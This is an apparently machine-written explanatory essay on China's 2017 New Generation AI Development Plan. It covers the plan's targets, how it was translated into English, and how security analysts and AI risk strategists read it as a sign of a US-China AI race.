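# How AI risk strategists read China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

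## What the 2017 plan says and how Chinese plans work

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is a Chinese government document that sets goals for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Its best-known goal is for China to become the world's "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030. Since then, some foreign readers have seen the plan as the intended start of a national effort to build machines as capable as people, while others have seen it as industrial policy written in the usual language of Chinese planning.

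The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is formally an instruction to officials. The State Council addressed it to every provincial government and central ministry, with a request in the covering notice to "carefully implement" it.

### Stages and targets

The plan has three stages. China was to match the most advanced AI work abroad by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and lead in AI as a whole by 2030. Each stage also has two output targets, one for a "core" AI industry and a larger one for "related industries". The yuan figures in the table come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and the dollar conversions come from Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

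| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels | over 150 billion RMB ($22.5 billion) | over 1 trillion RMB ($150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | over 400 billion RMB ($60.3 billion) | over 5 trillion RMB ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, "primary" innovation center | over 1 trillion RMB ($150.8 billion) | over 10 trillion RMB ($1.5 trillion) |

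These were steep targets. Ding cites a market-research estimate that put China's AI industry at 10 billion RMB in 2016 and about 15 billion in 2017, so the 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years. The plan doesn't define "core" or specify how to measure the industry's "scale" (*guimo*), which Ding takes to mean gross output (sales to final users plus sales to other industries). The best guide to "core" that Ding could find is a 2016 government plan, which separates core technologies such as chips, sensors, deep learning and computer vision from products such as smart cars, wearable devices and robots. Officials who define "core" broadly can report a much larger core industry, which makes it harder to judge whether China has met the targets.

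The word "primary" is also less definite than it looks in English. The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses *zhuyao*, which can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the" from "a". Xinhua, the state news agency, used "a major center" in *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The wording makes little difference to how ambitious the plan is, because the same passage calls for China to reach world-leading levels overall and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It matters more to readers who picture a contest with a single winner, because several countries can each be a major center.

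### What the plan contains

The research chapter covers eight fields of basic theory and eight groups of general technologies. Much of it was already familiar to computer scientists in 2017, including unsupervised learning, learning from small samples, natural language processing, and chips for neural networks. Some is more speculative, such as brain-inspired and quantum computing.

Later disputes are about whether any of the plan amounts to a program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to AI built for particular uses. The drafters hoped for hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and one item in a box of research topics contains a phrase that some readers translate as AGI. But Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology,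 distinguished the two at the official briefing that the State Council Information Office (2017) held the day after the release. He described the "new generation" as AI that rests on big data, with some mechanisms borrowed from brain science. He said that "strong AI", very close to human intelligence, would need breakthroughs in brain science, and that the usual international expectation for it was around 2050, which is twenty years after the plan ends. Li's ministry had helped to draft the plan and was about to run it, though his remarks at the briefing are not part of the plan itself.

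The plan's economic chapter covers manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, commerce and household goods, down to smart fisheries and parcel sorting. Another chapter covers schools, hospitals, elder care and transport. It also covers social control, in the same tone. The plan calls for AI to help courts collect evidence and analyze cases, and to give the police video analysis and biometric identification. The introduction says AI could detect "group cognition and psychological changes" promptly and would have an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

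One short chapter covers military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. It calls for using AI in command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment, and for civilian researchers to join military projects. The chapter is more important than its length suggests, since the sentence that defines the plan's main line lists national defense alongside the economy and society.

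The plan proposes recruiting leading scientists from abroad, making AI a university discipline and teaching it in primary and secondary schools. It sets a separate timetable for law and ethics, with ethical norms in some areas by 2020, initial laws and a capacity to assess and control AI safety by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. Most of the legal topics are practical, such as liability, privacy and rules for self-driving cars. The drafters were mainly concerned about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. A line about joint international study of "robot alienation and safety supervision" is the closest the plan comes to expressing the fear that people might lose control of very capable machines.

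According to the introduction, China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and led in speech and visual recognition. But it lacked major original results and trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, equipment and software. Its companies and institutes had not yet built an ecosystem with international influence, and it had far fewer top researchers than it needed. The first stage of the plan therefore aims to close these gaps.

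### Where the plan came from

The popular account begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the top player in the world. Ding reports that the first victory was a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The same story appears in an article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, and in Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. All three rely on two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government and who spoke to The New York Times. That is thin support for such a widely repeated claim, but Ding adds other evidence. The year's largest spike in Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" came right after AlphaGo's win, and in April 2016 military thinkers held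 a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making.

Officials gave a different account of the plan's origins. At the July briefing, Li Meng traced it to a July 2016 proposal by Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies for a major state program on AI. The leadership quickly agreed. The science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning agency, then drafted the text with several hundred experts from universities, institutes and companies. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, approved it. The two accounts are compatible, since the proposal came four months after Lee's defeat.

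American policy probably also influenced the plan. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Ding cites analysts who noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. He considers this influence a reasonable hypothesis but warns against mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government interprets events as one's own would.

Much of the plan's content came from earlier policies. A 2006 science plan had made homegrown innovation a goal and set up sixteen "megaprojects", large state research programs on chosen technologies. Made in China 2025, an industrial policy from 2015, extended that goal to advanced manufacturing. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016 under the "Internet+" policy. In its introduction to *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, Georgetown University's Center for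 Security and Emerging Technology describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. In February 2017 the government adopted "AI 2.0", a proposal from the Academy of Engineering, as the sixteenth in a new series of megaprojects running to 2030. The main research program therefore existed in outline five months before the 2017 plan came out. The State Council put it at the head of a group of projects labeled "1+N", where "N" stood for work already under way in fields such as chips, brain science and quantum computing.

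### The ministries

The State Council assigned the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan through a new AI Plan Implementation Office. The ministry is fairly small, but it controls most of the central government's research funding, as Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich explain in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). It had also run earlier state programs that produced some of the technology underlying AI.

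In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Lorand Laskai thought the science ministry was reasserting itself against other ministries and the academies, and adding a layer of bureaucracy that could harm the research. Ding saw a further sign of this in the plan's text. The earlier Internet+ plan had given four agencies the task of advancing the AI industry, and only the science ministry reappears in the 2017 plan.

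It is hard to tell from this how serious the rivalry was. The NDRC had helped write the document, and when the new office started work in late 2017, about fifteen other agencies had seats in it, three of them from the military. But the other ministries did not wait for the science ministry's lead. The NDRC, which can hand out grants at its own discretion, announced an industry alliance of more than 200 companies. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own three-year plan, with targets specific enough to check. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), they include 96 percent average accuracy for Chinese speech recognition by 2020, a false negative rate under 1 percent for medical imaging systems, and a 90 percent market share for smart televisions. These are product specifications, and an official could meet all of them without coming any nearer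 to AGI.

### From Beijing to the mayor's office

A Chinese plan of this kind works mainly as a signal. Laskai describes such documents as the leadership's way of telling ministry and provincial officials what it now regards as a priority, and he found few concrete steps in this one. Matt Sheehan traced the signal's effect on cities in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He first compares AI with high-speed rail. Central officials designed the rail network, state companies largely built it, and the central government spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in ten years. Private technology companies were driving AI, so the State Council's plan was closer to a "wish list". By Sheehan's count of the English text, the headline objectives that caught foreign attention take up 530 words and the tasks take up 6,704. The tasks gave mayors hundreds of things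 to try, while the objectives were too abstract to guide them.

Local officials have an incentive to pursue AI projects because they want promotion. The Communist Party evaluates them, and once the State Council had endorsed AI so prominently, an AI project became a way to stand out. An ambitious official picks something from the list that suits the district and supports it with subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. A university in Shandong opened a center for medical and marine AI. Sheehan expected waste and corruption on the order of tens of billions of dollars, and thought the officials involved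 did too. He made exceptions for chips and military work, where Beijing gave more direct orders.

Sheehan's account is persuasive, but part of it is inference. He acknowledges that the Party does not publish its criteria for evaluating officials. Some of the local spending also came before the plan. Ding notes that Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. The plan probably sped up and steered a rush that had already begun. Central and local bodies also worked together. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) reports that in November 2018 the science ministry and the city of Beijing jointly announced an AI plan for the capital and set up a research academy there.

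Sheehan thought the method best suited to the plan's economic goals, where the technology already worked and subsidies could help turn it into products faster. He was less sure about research, because fundamental breakthroughs are rare and more money does not reliably produce them. Hundreds of small local projects would be an odd way to pursue AGI. This supports the industrial-policy reading of the plan's local implementation, but not necessarily of the megaproject, which emphasizes basic theory.

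It is unclear how much central money backed the plan. The plan has no total budget, and its funding chapter relies on existing government funds and private capital, with the state in a guiding role. The science minister, Wan Gang, had promised a special research fund in March 2017 but did not disclose the amount, according to *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030*, in the South China Morning Post. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, concluded that the plan created no new financial mechanism and instead turned an existing system of government venture funds toward AI. Ding put more weight on the megaproject, a status he says brings substantial funding, though he also mentions the cynical view that megaprojects repackage programs the ministries already run. "Little central money" is therefore a fair description of the document,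 but a less reliable one of what the Chinese state went on to spend.

### The AI risk strategists

The plan's foreign readers included AI risk strategists, the researchers, funders and advisers who work out how to reduce large-scale dangers from advanced AI. In 2017 they were few, and most of them worked at a handful of institutes, foundations and AI companies. They included people Ding thanks for comments on his report, such as Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, Eric Drexler, Helen Toner and Luke Muehlhauser. Their main concern was AGI, and they tended to picture its development as a race between laboratories. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a version of this race mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first advanced AI and each able to go faster by skimping on safety. The model does not depend on which country a team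 belongs to, and people usually had in mind companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. A plan from the Chinese cabinet, with a deadline for leading the world, suggested that governments might be the competitors instead.

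## The first English translation and its translators' verdict

Readers who didn't know Chinese at first relied on news reports and summaries of the plan. On 1 August 2017, twelve days after its release, four analysts published a full English translation through DigiChina, a project of the Washington think tank New America that translates and analyzes Chinese digital policy. They were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, who later became known for her work on the Chinese military. Triolo had spent more than 25 years in the US government, mostly following China's rise in science, technology and cyber affairs. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* (2019) counts the plan among the project's first major translations.

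Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that this became the standard English version. *China AI Strategy*, a summary of Chinese policy by George Washington University's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, relies on it. Florida State University's computer science department has a copy of the original New America PDF on its website. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) thanked all four translators by name, among others, though for their work on Chinese AI documents in general. In 2021 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on China, reprinted the translation in its *In Their Own Words* series. The institute's web page reproduces the translators' introductory note but omits the commentaries they published alongside the text.

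The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) produced a separate English version of the State Council document, by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo. It is undated, so it is unclear which translation came first. The FLIA version is harder to follow. It has "subversive" breakthroughs where DigiChina has "disruptive" ones, and it turns the "two centennial goals", tied to the hundredth anniversaries of the Communist Party and the People's Republic, into "two hundred years" goals. DigiChina's English is also unclear in places. Like the FLIA version, it tells officials to "adhere to the trinity", which in the Chinese means pursuing research, products and industry together.

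DigiChina originally called the document the "Next Generation" plan. Webster changed this to "New Generation" in October 2018 to match the project's other work. The Chinese word means "new". "New" also fits better with Li Meng's description of the "new generation" as AI based on big data, because "next" suggests a technology that has yet to arrive.

### Three commentaries

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) offered three separate interpretations of the plan, which they had translated together. Their joint introduction warned that its language was vague and its ambitions grandiose, but they thought it contained real signals about policy.

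Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot", since the American program to put people on the Moon had a simple, clear objective. He thought the Chinese plan was closer to a list for Santa, and that its drafters had little idea how to achieve the items on it other than by spending money. In his view, they had included some phrases only to soothe parts of a bureaucracy whose consensus they needed.

Creemers traced this to how China plans. Planners begin with a "dominant contradiction", the main tension of a historical period. In 2017 he described it as the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Planners derive layers of smaller problems from this contradiction, then write plans to solve them. Creemers saw a precedent in "informatization", the long campaign to spread computing and the internet through government and society. That campaign also had several aims, including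 better public services and more central knowledge of what local officials were doing. Internet use grew quickly and some companies became very successful, but officials neglected security and compatibility, which caused lasting problems.

Creemers thought foreigners could not ignore the plan, because drafting it had taken "real political capital" and he expected considerable resources to follow. But he considered it a mistake to see the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination". Modernizing the military was one of its many goals. He argued that foreign analysts tend to ask how Chinese policies affect the rest of the world, while Chinese officials were concentrating on problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an aging country, transport in large cities and the conduct of civil servants.

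The moonshot comparison bears on the AGI reading because a national program to build AGI would need the kind of central objective that Creemers found missing. But neither he nor his three colleagues discussed AGI by name. In August 2017 they were arguing about economic policy, bureaucracy and national power.

Triolo and Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They described the Ministry of Science and Technology as waning and thought the science bureaucracy was using AI to stay relevant. The drafters had linked AI to nearly every other major state science program and put it under a "leading small group" for science and technology reform, one of several bodies through which President Xi Jinping exercises power. Another such group, for cybersecurity and informatization, sometimes competed with this one. Laskai came to a similar conclusion about the ministry that month.

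Triolo and Webster also doubted that the plan would be decisive, because private companies held the important data and could attract the best people, and existing momentum would already put China among the leaders in several applications by 2030. They thought that if AI transformed government services, the companies and agencies running it could become a new center of power inside the Chinese state. They credited the drafters with an "uncommonly foresighted approach" to law and ethics, and urged the United States and the European Union to develop approaches based on their own values.

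The translators were skeptical that one country could lead AI as a whole. Many applications depend on data from a particular language, culture or place. A company with the world's best software for processing Chinese could not necessarily sell it in other languages, and self-driving cars need detailed local maps. A research effort that led in every area would have to cross national borders. This is a good argument about AI built for particular uses, which is what the plan mostly describes. It applies less well to AGI, since a single system that could do most cognitive work would be less tied to particular markets. The language example is also weaker now, because large language models work in many languages.

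Kania began with international competition, which she saw as central to how Chinese leaders think about technology. She considered the plan's focus on innovation more than rhetoric because it came with a detailed agenda, with "sustained focus and significant funding". She wrote that China might lead the world in a new AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She paid particular attention to research that could change how AI works, including autonomous learning, brain-inspired systems and quantum-accelerated machine learning. She also described China's plans to acquire what it lacked by recruiting scientists through programs such as Thousand Talents, buying companies abroad and setting up research centers there. She expected more friction over these purchases, since Chinese investment in Silicon Valley start-ups was already adding to a debate in Washington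 about stricter reviews.

Kania's account is more cautious than the phrase about surpassing the United States suggests. She reported the weaknesses the drafters admitted, wrote that the course of the research agenda "remains to be seen", and did not expect transfers between civilian and military projects to be straightforward. Her claim about funding was the hardest to verify because the plan has no total budget. All four translators expected substantial government spending, but in August 2017 this was partly a forecast.

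The four had agreed on a common translation, so they differed in which motives they emphasized. Kania's interpretation fits the part of the introduction where the drafters call AI a new focus of international competition. Creemers's fits a passage two paragraphs later on aging, environmental limits and public services. The same officials could easily have had both motives, and showing which mattered more would take evidence about their later spending and decisions. In its 2019 retrospective, DigiChina set out the three views without choosing among them, and suggested that the drafters might call their target dates "educated guesses".

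### The wording of the 2030 goal

The most widely repeated phrase was the promise to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council's Chinese wording is *chengwei shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin* (成为世界主要人工智能创新中心), literally "become world main artificial intelligence innovation center". *Zhuyao* (主要) can mean "primary", "major", "main" or "principal".

An English translator has to choose between one center and several. "The world's primary center" refers to a single place, because "the world's" makes the noun definite. Other countries may have centers, but those rank below China's. Xinhua's "a major center" doesn't imply that ranking. The FLIA translators chose the weaker adjective but kept the definite article, writing "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". That also suggests a single leading center, so "the" matters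 more here than the choice between "major" and "primary".

Kania preferred "premier", which suggests prestige or quality as well as being first. She used it on 27 July in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article for The Diplomat that a Chinese trade magazine later reprinted in its English edition. She used it again in her commentary of 1 August, although the translation she had signed and the joint introduction both had "primary". She apparently regarded the two words as interchangeable.

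Other passages in the Chinese text help a little. The plan also uses *shijie zhuyao* before "developed countries", and both teams of translators wrote "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. Elsewhere, *zhuyao* describes AI as the "main driving force" of China's industrial upgrading by 2025, where the singular is natural. DigiChina therefore translated one Chinese word as "major", "main" and "primary". That is normal in translation, but English readers cannot see that the famous adjective is an ordinary word in Chinese.

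The drafters used neither of two words that would have removed the ambiguity. *Zhiyi* (之一) would have made China "one of" the world's main centers, and *zui* (最), meaning "most", would have put it clearly first. In another passage they wrote that China's AI should "join the front ranks of the world" (跻身世界前列), which implies that other countries are there too. The closest parallels in the text thus favor "a major center", though they don't rule out "the main center".

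Both full translations also omit a qualifier in the same sentence. In the Chinese, AI theory, technology and applications should reach a world-leading level *zongti* (总体), "overall" or "on the whole". China Justice Observer (2017), a website on Chinese law, kept the qualifier in a short summary, which says China's AI "will generally be world-leading". Omitting it makes the goal sound more like leadership in every branch of the field, whereas the Chinese wording would let China trail in some technologies and still meet the goal.

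China's English-language outlets used the indefinite article. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), on the government's website, has "a global innovation center", and Zhang's *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), in China Daily, has "an innovation center". Both articles appeared on the day the plan was released, so their wording could not have been softened in response to foreign alarm. But they are brief summaries for a foreign audience, and both omit *zhuyao*, so they are weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

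Some foreign summaries instead described the goal as sole leadership. On 31 July, the day before the DigiChina translation came out, Feldman (2017) wrote on the supercomputing site TOP500 that China planned to become "the world leader" in AI. Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of government trade measures, used the phrase "unquestioned world leader", though nothing in the Chinese sentence corresponds to "unquestioned". These versions turn a high national ambition into a contest for one position, as in the state-race view of advanced AI. That interpretation was already in circulation, though the translators' "primary" made it easier.

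### Triolo and Goodrich's correction

In a February 2018 essay for New America, Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich corrected a different mistake. They wrote that the plan had prompted "numerous unfounded reports" that China had surpassed the United States or was leading the world in AI. People had apparently mistaken the plan's 2030 target for a description of the present. A month earlier, the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank with government connections, had acknowledged that China trailed the United States on most indicators.

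Their evidence was strongest on chips, which Goodrich knew from his job as vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. China's large technology companies ran their AI applications on foreign chips. The state's main chip fund had invested in only one Chinese maker of graphics processors, and that company was at least ten years behind the leading products. The fund had invested in no Chinese company making general-purpose processors or reprogrammable chips, while more than $40 billion was going into memory chips and chip factories. Fewer than a dozen Chinese universities had advanced AI programs, compared with many dozens in the United States. China did lead in funding. The research firm CB Insights estimated that Chinese companies received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, and American companies 38 percent.

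Triolo and Goodrich also looked at what the plan had changed in its first seven months. The government had named a "national team" of four companies, assigning smart cities to Alibaba, self-driving vehicles to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. All four were already doing this work, and officials seemed "keen to take credit" for it. Earlier national pushes on the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013 appeared to have faded, and the AI plan might too.

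Their findings on funding partly supported Kania. They judged the Chinese government's AI initiatives the most ambitious and best funded of any country that had made AI a priority. But the government published no total for AI research spending, and they thought companies were very likely spending more than the state. Officials had so far mostly redirected a limited number of existing programs in robotics, medical devices and information technology.

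These corrections could have reached the AI risk strategists through Ding, who thanks both Kania and Goodrich for comments on the report he published the following month. But even specialists found it hard to avoid writing as if there would be a single winner. In a table of Chinese policy documents, Triolo and Goodrich summarized the 2017 plan as a "roadmap for China to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". "Dominate" is stronger than "primary", the word Triolo had helped choose seven months earlier.

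## How security analysts carried the plan to Washington

*The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (Kania, 2017) presented the plan to readers of Lawfare, a website on national security law, on 28 July 2017, four days before the full translation came out. It drew attention to the plan's chapter on military-civil fusion. Kania and Gregory Allen were both adjunct fellows at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works mainly on defense. Over the next few years, their writing and one CNAS event in particular helped make the Chinese plan an argument for an American one.

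Allen and Kania set out the argument in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, which *Foreign Policy* published on 8 September 2017. They criticized the Trump administration and found the Chinese plan "strikingly similar" to the Obama administration's three AI reports. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, closer cooperation between companies and the state, more trained people, and preparation for AI's risks and job losses.

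They argued that China was now more likely to carry out these policies. The Trump budget would have cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 percent, to $175 million, and more than 70 of the 100 positions in the White House science office were empty. For China, they cited a 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) semiconductor fund announced in 2014. That figure looks too high as a measure of central government spending. Allen later reported that the first national chip fund, set up in 2014, had invested 138.7 billion yuan ($20.5 billion).

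The plan's similarity to the Obama reports is weak evidence of copying, since almost any government advised by computer scientists would want research money and trained people. The similarity also makes the plan look more like civilian policy than preparation for war, because the Obama reports were largely about research, the economy and jobs.

Allen and Kania's national security argument concerned companies' willingness to work with the military. They wrote that when Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind required Google to keep the laboratory's research out of military and government surveillance work. Chinese companies were less reluctant to do such work, and military-civil fusion gave officials ways to reward cooperation. Their examples were a planned laboratory at Tsinghua University and a national deep-learning laboratory that the search company Baidu led with partners including a university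 prominent in military aerospace. Both were early steps, and neither put a Chinese company's AI into a weapon.

### "Battlefield Singularity"

At the end of November, Kania (2017) supported the military argument in much more detail in *Battlefield Singularity*. She used public sources in Chinese, including official plans, news reports, patents, technical journals and articles by military scholars, as well as conversations with academics from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

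Her main claim was that PLA strategists expected warfare to shift from its current "informatized" form, which depends on information technology, to an "intelligentized" form that would depend on AI. The PLA had fallen behind in the shift to informatized warfare and feared another "generational gap" with American forces. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted".

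Some of these strategists foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds. Commanders would then supervise the machines without making each decision. AI risk strategists generally use "singularity" to mean a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. Kania stated in a footnote that by AI she meant narrow AI, not general AI.

Kania found the PLA especially interested in using AI to help commanders. Its researchers had studied Deep Green, an American military project from the mid-2000s that aimed to generate options for a commander and predict their results. In September 2017 an AI system beat human teams 7 to 1 at a Chinese war-gaming competition. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had built a command aid that admirers called an "external brain". Some units had reportedly received it by December 2015, at least as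 an experiment, but Kania could not tell how much it actually did.

She called her analysis "somewhat speculative." She wrote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, that its officers probably disagreed, and that public sources could not show how well most of the reported systems worked. She also warned that she had seen only one reference to one group of military experts.

Her sources show that the Chinese military was interested in AI more than a year before the State Council released its plan. The article she cites for the battlefield singularity appeared in March 2016, within days of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and by 2 April a Chinese military journal had summarized the PLA workshop on the match.

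### What military-civil fusion supports

The plan's chapter on military-civil fusion does show that the leadership wanted the armed forces to benefit from civilian AI, as do other measures. Xi Jinping had headed a new commission on military-civil fusion since early 2017, and in August the science ministry and Liu's commission issued a joint plan for such fusion. Some cooperation already existed. Kania reports that the speech-recognition company iFlytek had held a license to supply the PLA since 2014, and that the PLA had used video technology from the surveillance company Hikvision to record and analyze training exercises.

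Officials wanted the military and civilian sectors to share technology, but this was difficult in practice. The PLA had tended to buy from the established defense industry, private companies had trouble meeting its standards, and some were reluctant to cooperate. The PLA could use machine translation for intelligence work fairly easily, but other systems would need retraining on military data, which was hard to collect, especially about an opponent's forces. In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (May 2018), Kania still saw "considerable challenges" to deeper fusion. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) found that the PLA had made AI a priority but that outsiders could not accurately measure how far it had integrated the technology into its forces.

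The plan is also a poor source for the pace of any military race. It sets numerical targets for the AI industry's output but none for weapons or military spending. Xi was more direct in his October 2017 speech to the Party Congress, when he told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

A race also requires each side to respond to the other, and on this point Kania's military sources are more useful than the plan. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for preserving America's military advantage through AI, robotics and related technologies, and feared a "technological surprise attack" if their own forces fell behind. This is good evidence that the PLA saw itself as competing with the American military, and an analyst could have reached that conclusion without the State Council's plan.

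### Schmidt's three dates

Four weeks before Kania's report came out, CNAS held a conference on AI and global security. The main speaker was Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), a CNAS transcript that Allen helped prepare, records Schmidt saying that he had read the Chinese strategy and that it was "pretty simple". He dated the strategy to "a month ago", though it was more than three months old.

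| Year | The plan's target for China | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, a "primary" innovation center | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

His version of the 2020 target is reasonably close to the plan's. For 2025, he dropped the word "some", which turned leadership in parts of the field into general superiority, and he compared China with the United States, whereas the plan compared it with the world. For 2030, he replaced leading with dominating. He said that each target "will" be met, and then told the audience that the Chinese government had said so.

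Schmidt himself assumed that the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". That would put parity in about 2022, two years later than in his summary of the plan. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

Some press reports confused Schmidt's summary of the plan with his own forecast. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented 2025, the plan's second date, as his own prediction. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017) reported that he expected China to pass the United States "extremely quickly", although in the transcript he uses those words about catching up. Washington Examiner's *Google* described the plan to dominate AI as the Chinese military's. The NZ Herald more accurately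 described the goal as becoming the world's primary innovation center. A State Department official had already misstated the claim during questions at the event, telling Schmidt he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Schmidt did not correct the date.

Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was in the audience. He told Breaking Defense afterwards that the speech had reminded him of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations and saying "We will bury you". Work wanted a response from the highest levels of government, like the one that followed Sputnik. He suggested free education for promising AI students, who would in return serve in a reserve corps while working in industry. Work had also originated the Third Offset, the strategy that PLA researchers were studying closely.

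Work also said that the Chinese expected AI to raise their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030. Kania traces what is evidently the same figure to the accounting firm PwC, which had estimated a 26 percent boost to China's GDP by that year. Attributing the forecast to the Chinese government made Beijing sound more confident than the evidence showed.

Schmidt compared the moment to Sputnik too, and to the building of the interstate highways. He wanted more federal money for basic research and an immigration policy that would admit talented computer scientists from countries such as Iran. He said openly that he wanted them to work for Google. Defense One noted that he had criticized Trump's immigration policy before, but never on national security grounds. The plan gave him a new argument for policies he already favored. This helps explain why he chose its most alarming interpretation, though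 it doesn't make the policies wrong.

He had in mind a race over industries and military power, and did not describe the plan as a bid for AGI. He thought that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, in London. He dismissed a question about rival superintelligences as material for a movie. AI risk strategists worried about something different, but they were in contact with the security analysts. Miles Brundage commented on a draft of Kania's report, and Helen Toner later did the same for Allen.

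In September, Allen and Kania described a plan to exceed all other nations by 2030. In December, Allen wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, which is closer to Schmidt's summary than to the plan. His paper, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), cites Schmidt's warning in its first sentence. In his report the following March, Ding disputed the broader claim that China was winning.

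### An arms race?

Schmidt disliked the term "arms race". When the State Department official pressed him on it, he replied that a Chinese lead would not necessarily mean an arms race, and that countries can defend themselves against cyberattacks in a way they can't against nuclear weapons. Asked about export limits, he said that AI has no equivalent of the fissile material that governments control to stop the spread of bombs. Journalists used the term more readily. At the end of November, Cohen (2017), in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, reported for CNN on Work's view that America faced another "Sputnik moment".

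Kania had used the term "arms race" herself in a March 2017 article called "The Next U.S.-China Arms Race: Artificial Intelligence?" In *Battlefield Singularity* she treated an arms race as a danger, writing that growing competition "could result in destabilizing arms race dynamics". She did not reject the label there, but her analysis contains several reasons to think it too narrow. AI covers many techniques with civilian as well as military uses, and private companies do most of the leading work. Knowledge and people cross borders too easily for a government to guard AI as it would a stock of weapons. She also thought both countries could gain from working together on AI safety and technical standards.

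Her main fear was that two militaries, each trying to act first, might automate more and more decisions, and that their systems might then interact in ways neither had expected. Having more AI than the opponent would not remove that risk. She therefore recommended that the Pentagon test its systems for possible accidents, study how AI could make a crisis worse, and support unofficial or semi-official talks with China. She thought an outright ban on autonomous weapons was probably infeasible.

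### Allen's meetings in China

Allen went to China four times in the second half of 2018 to attend conferences and meet officials, military researchers and company executives. He came back convinced that much American commentary was very inaccurate. In February 2019, he reported that Chinese officials also feared an AI arms race.

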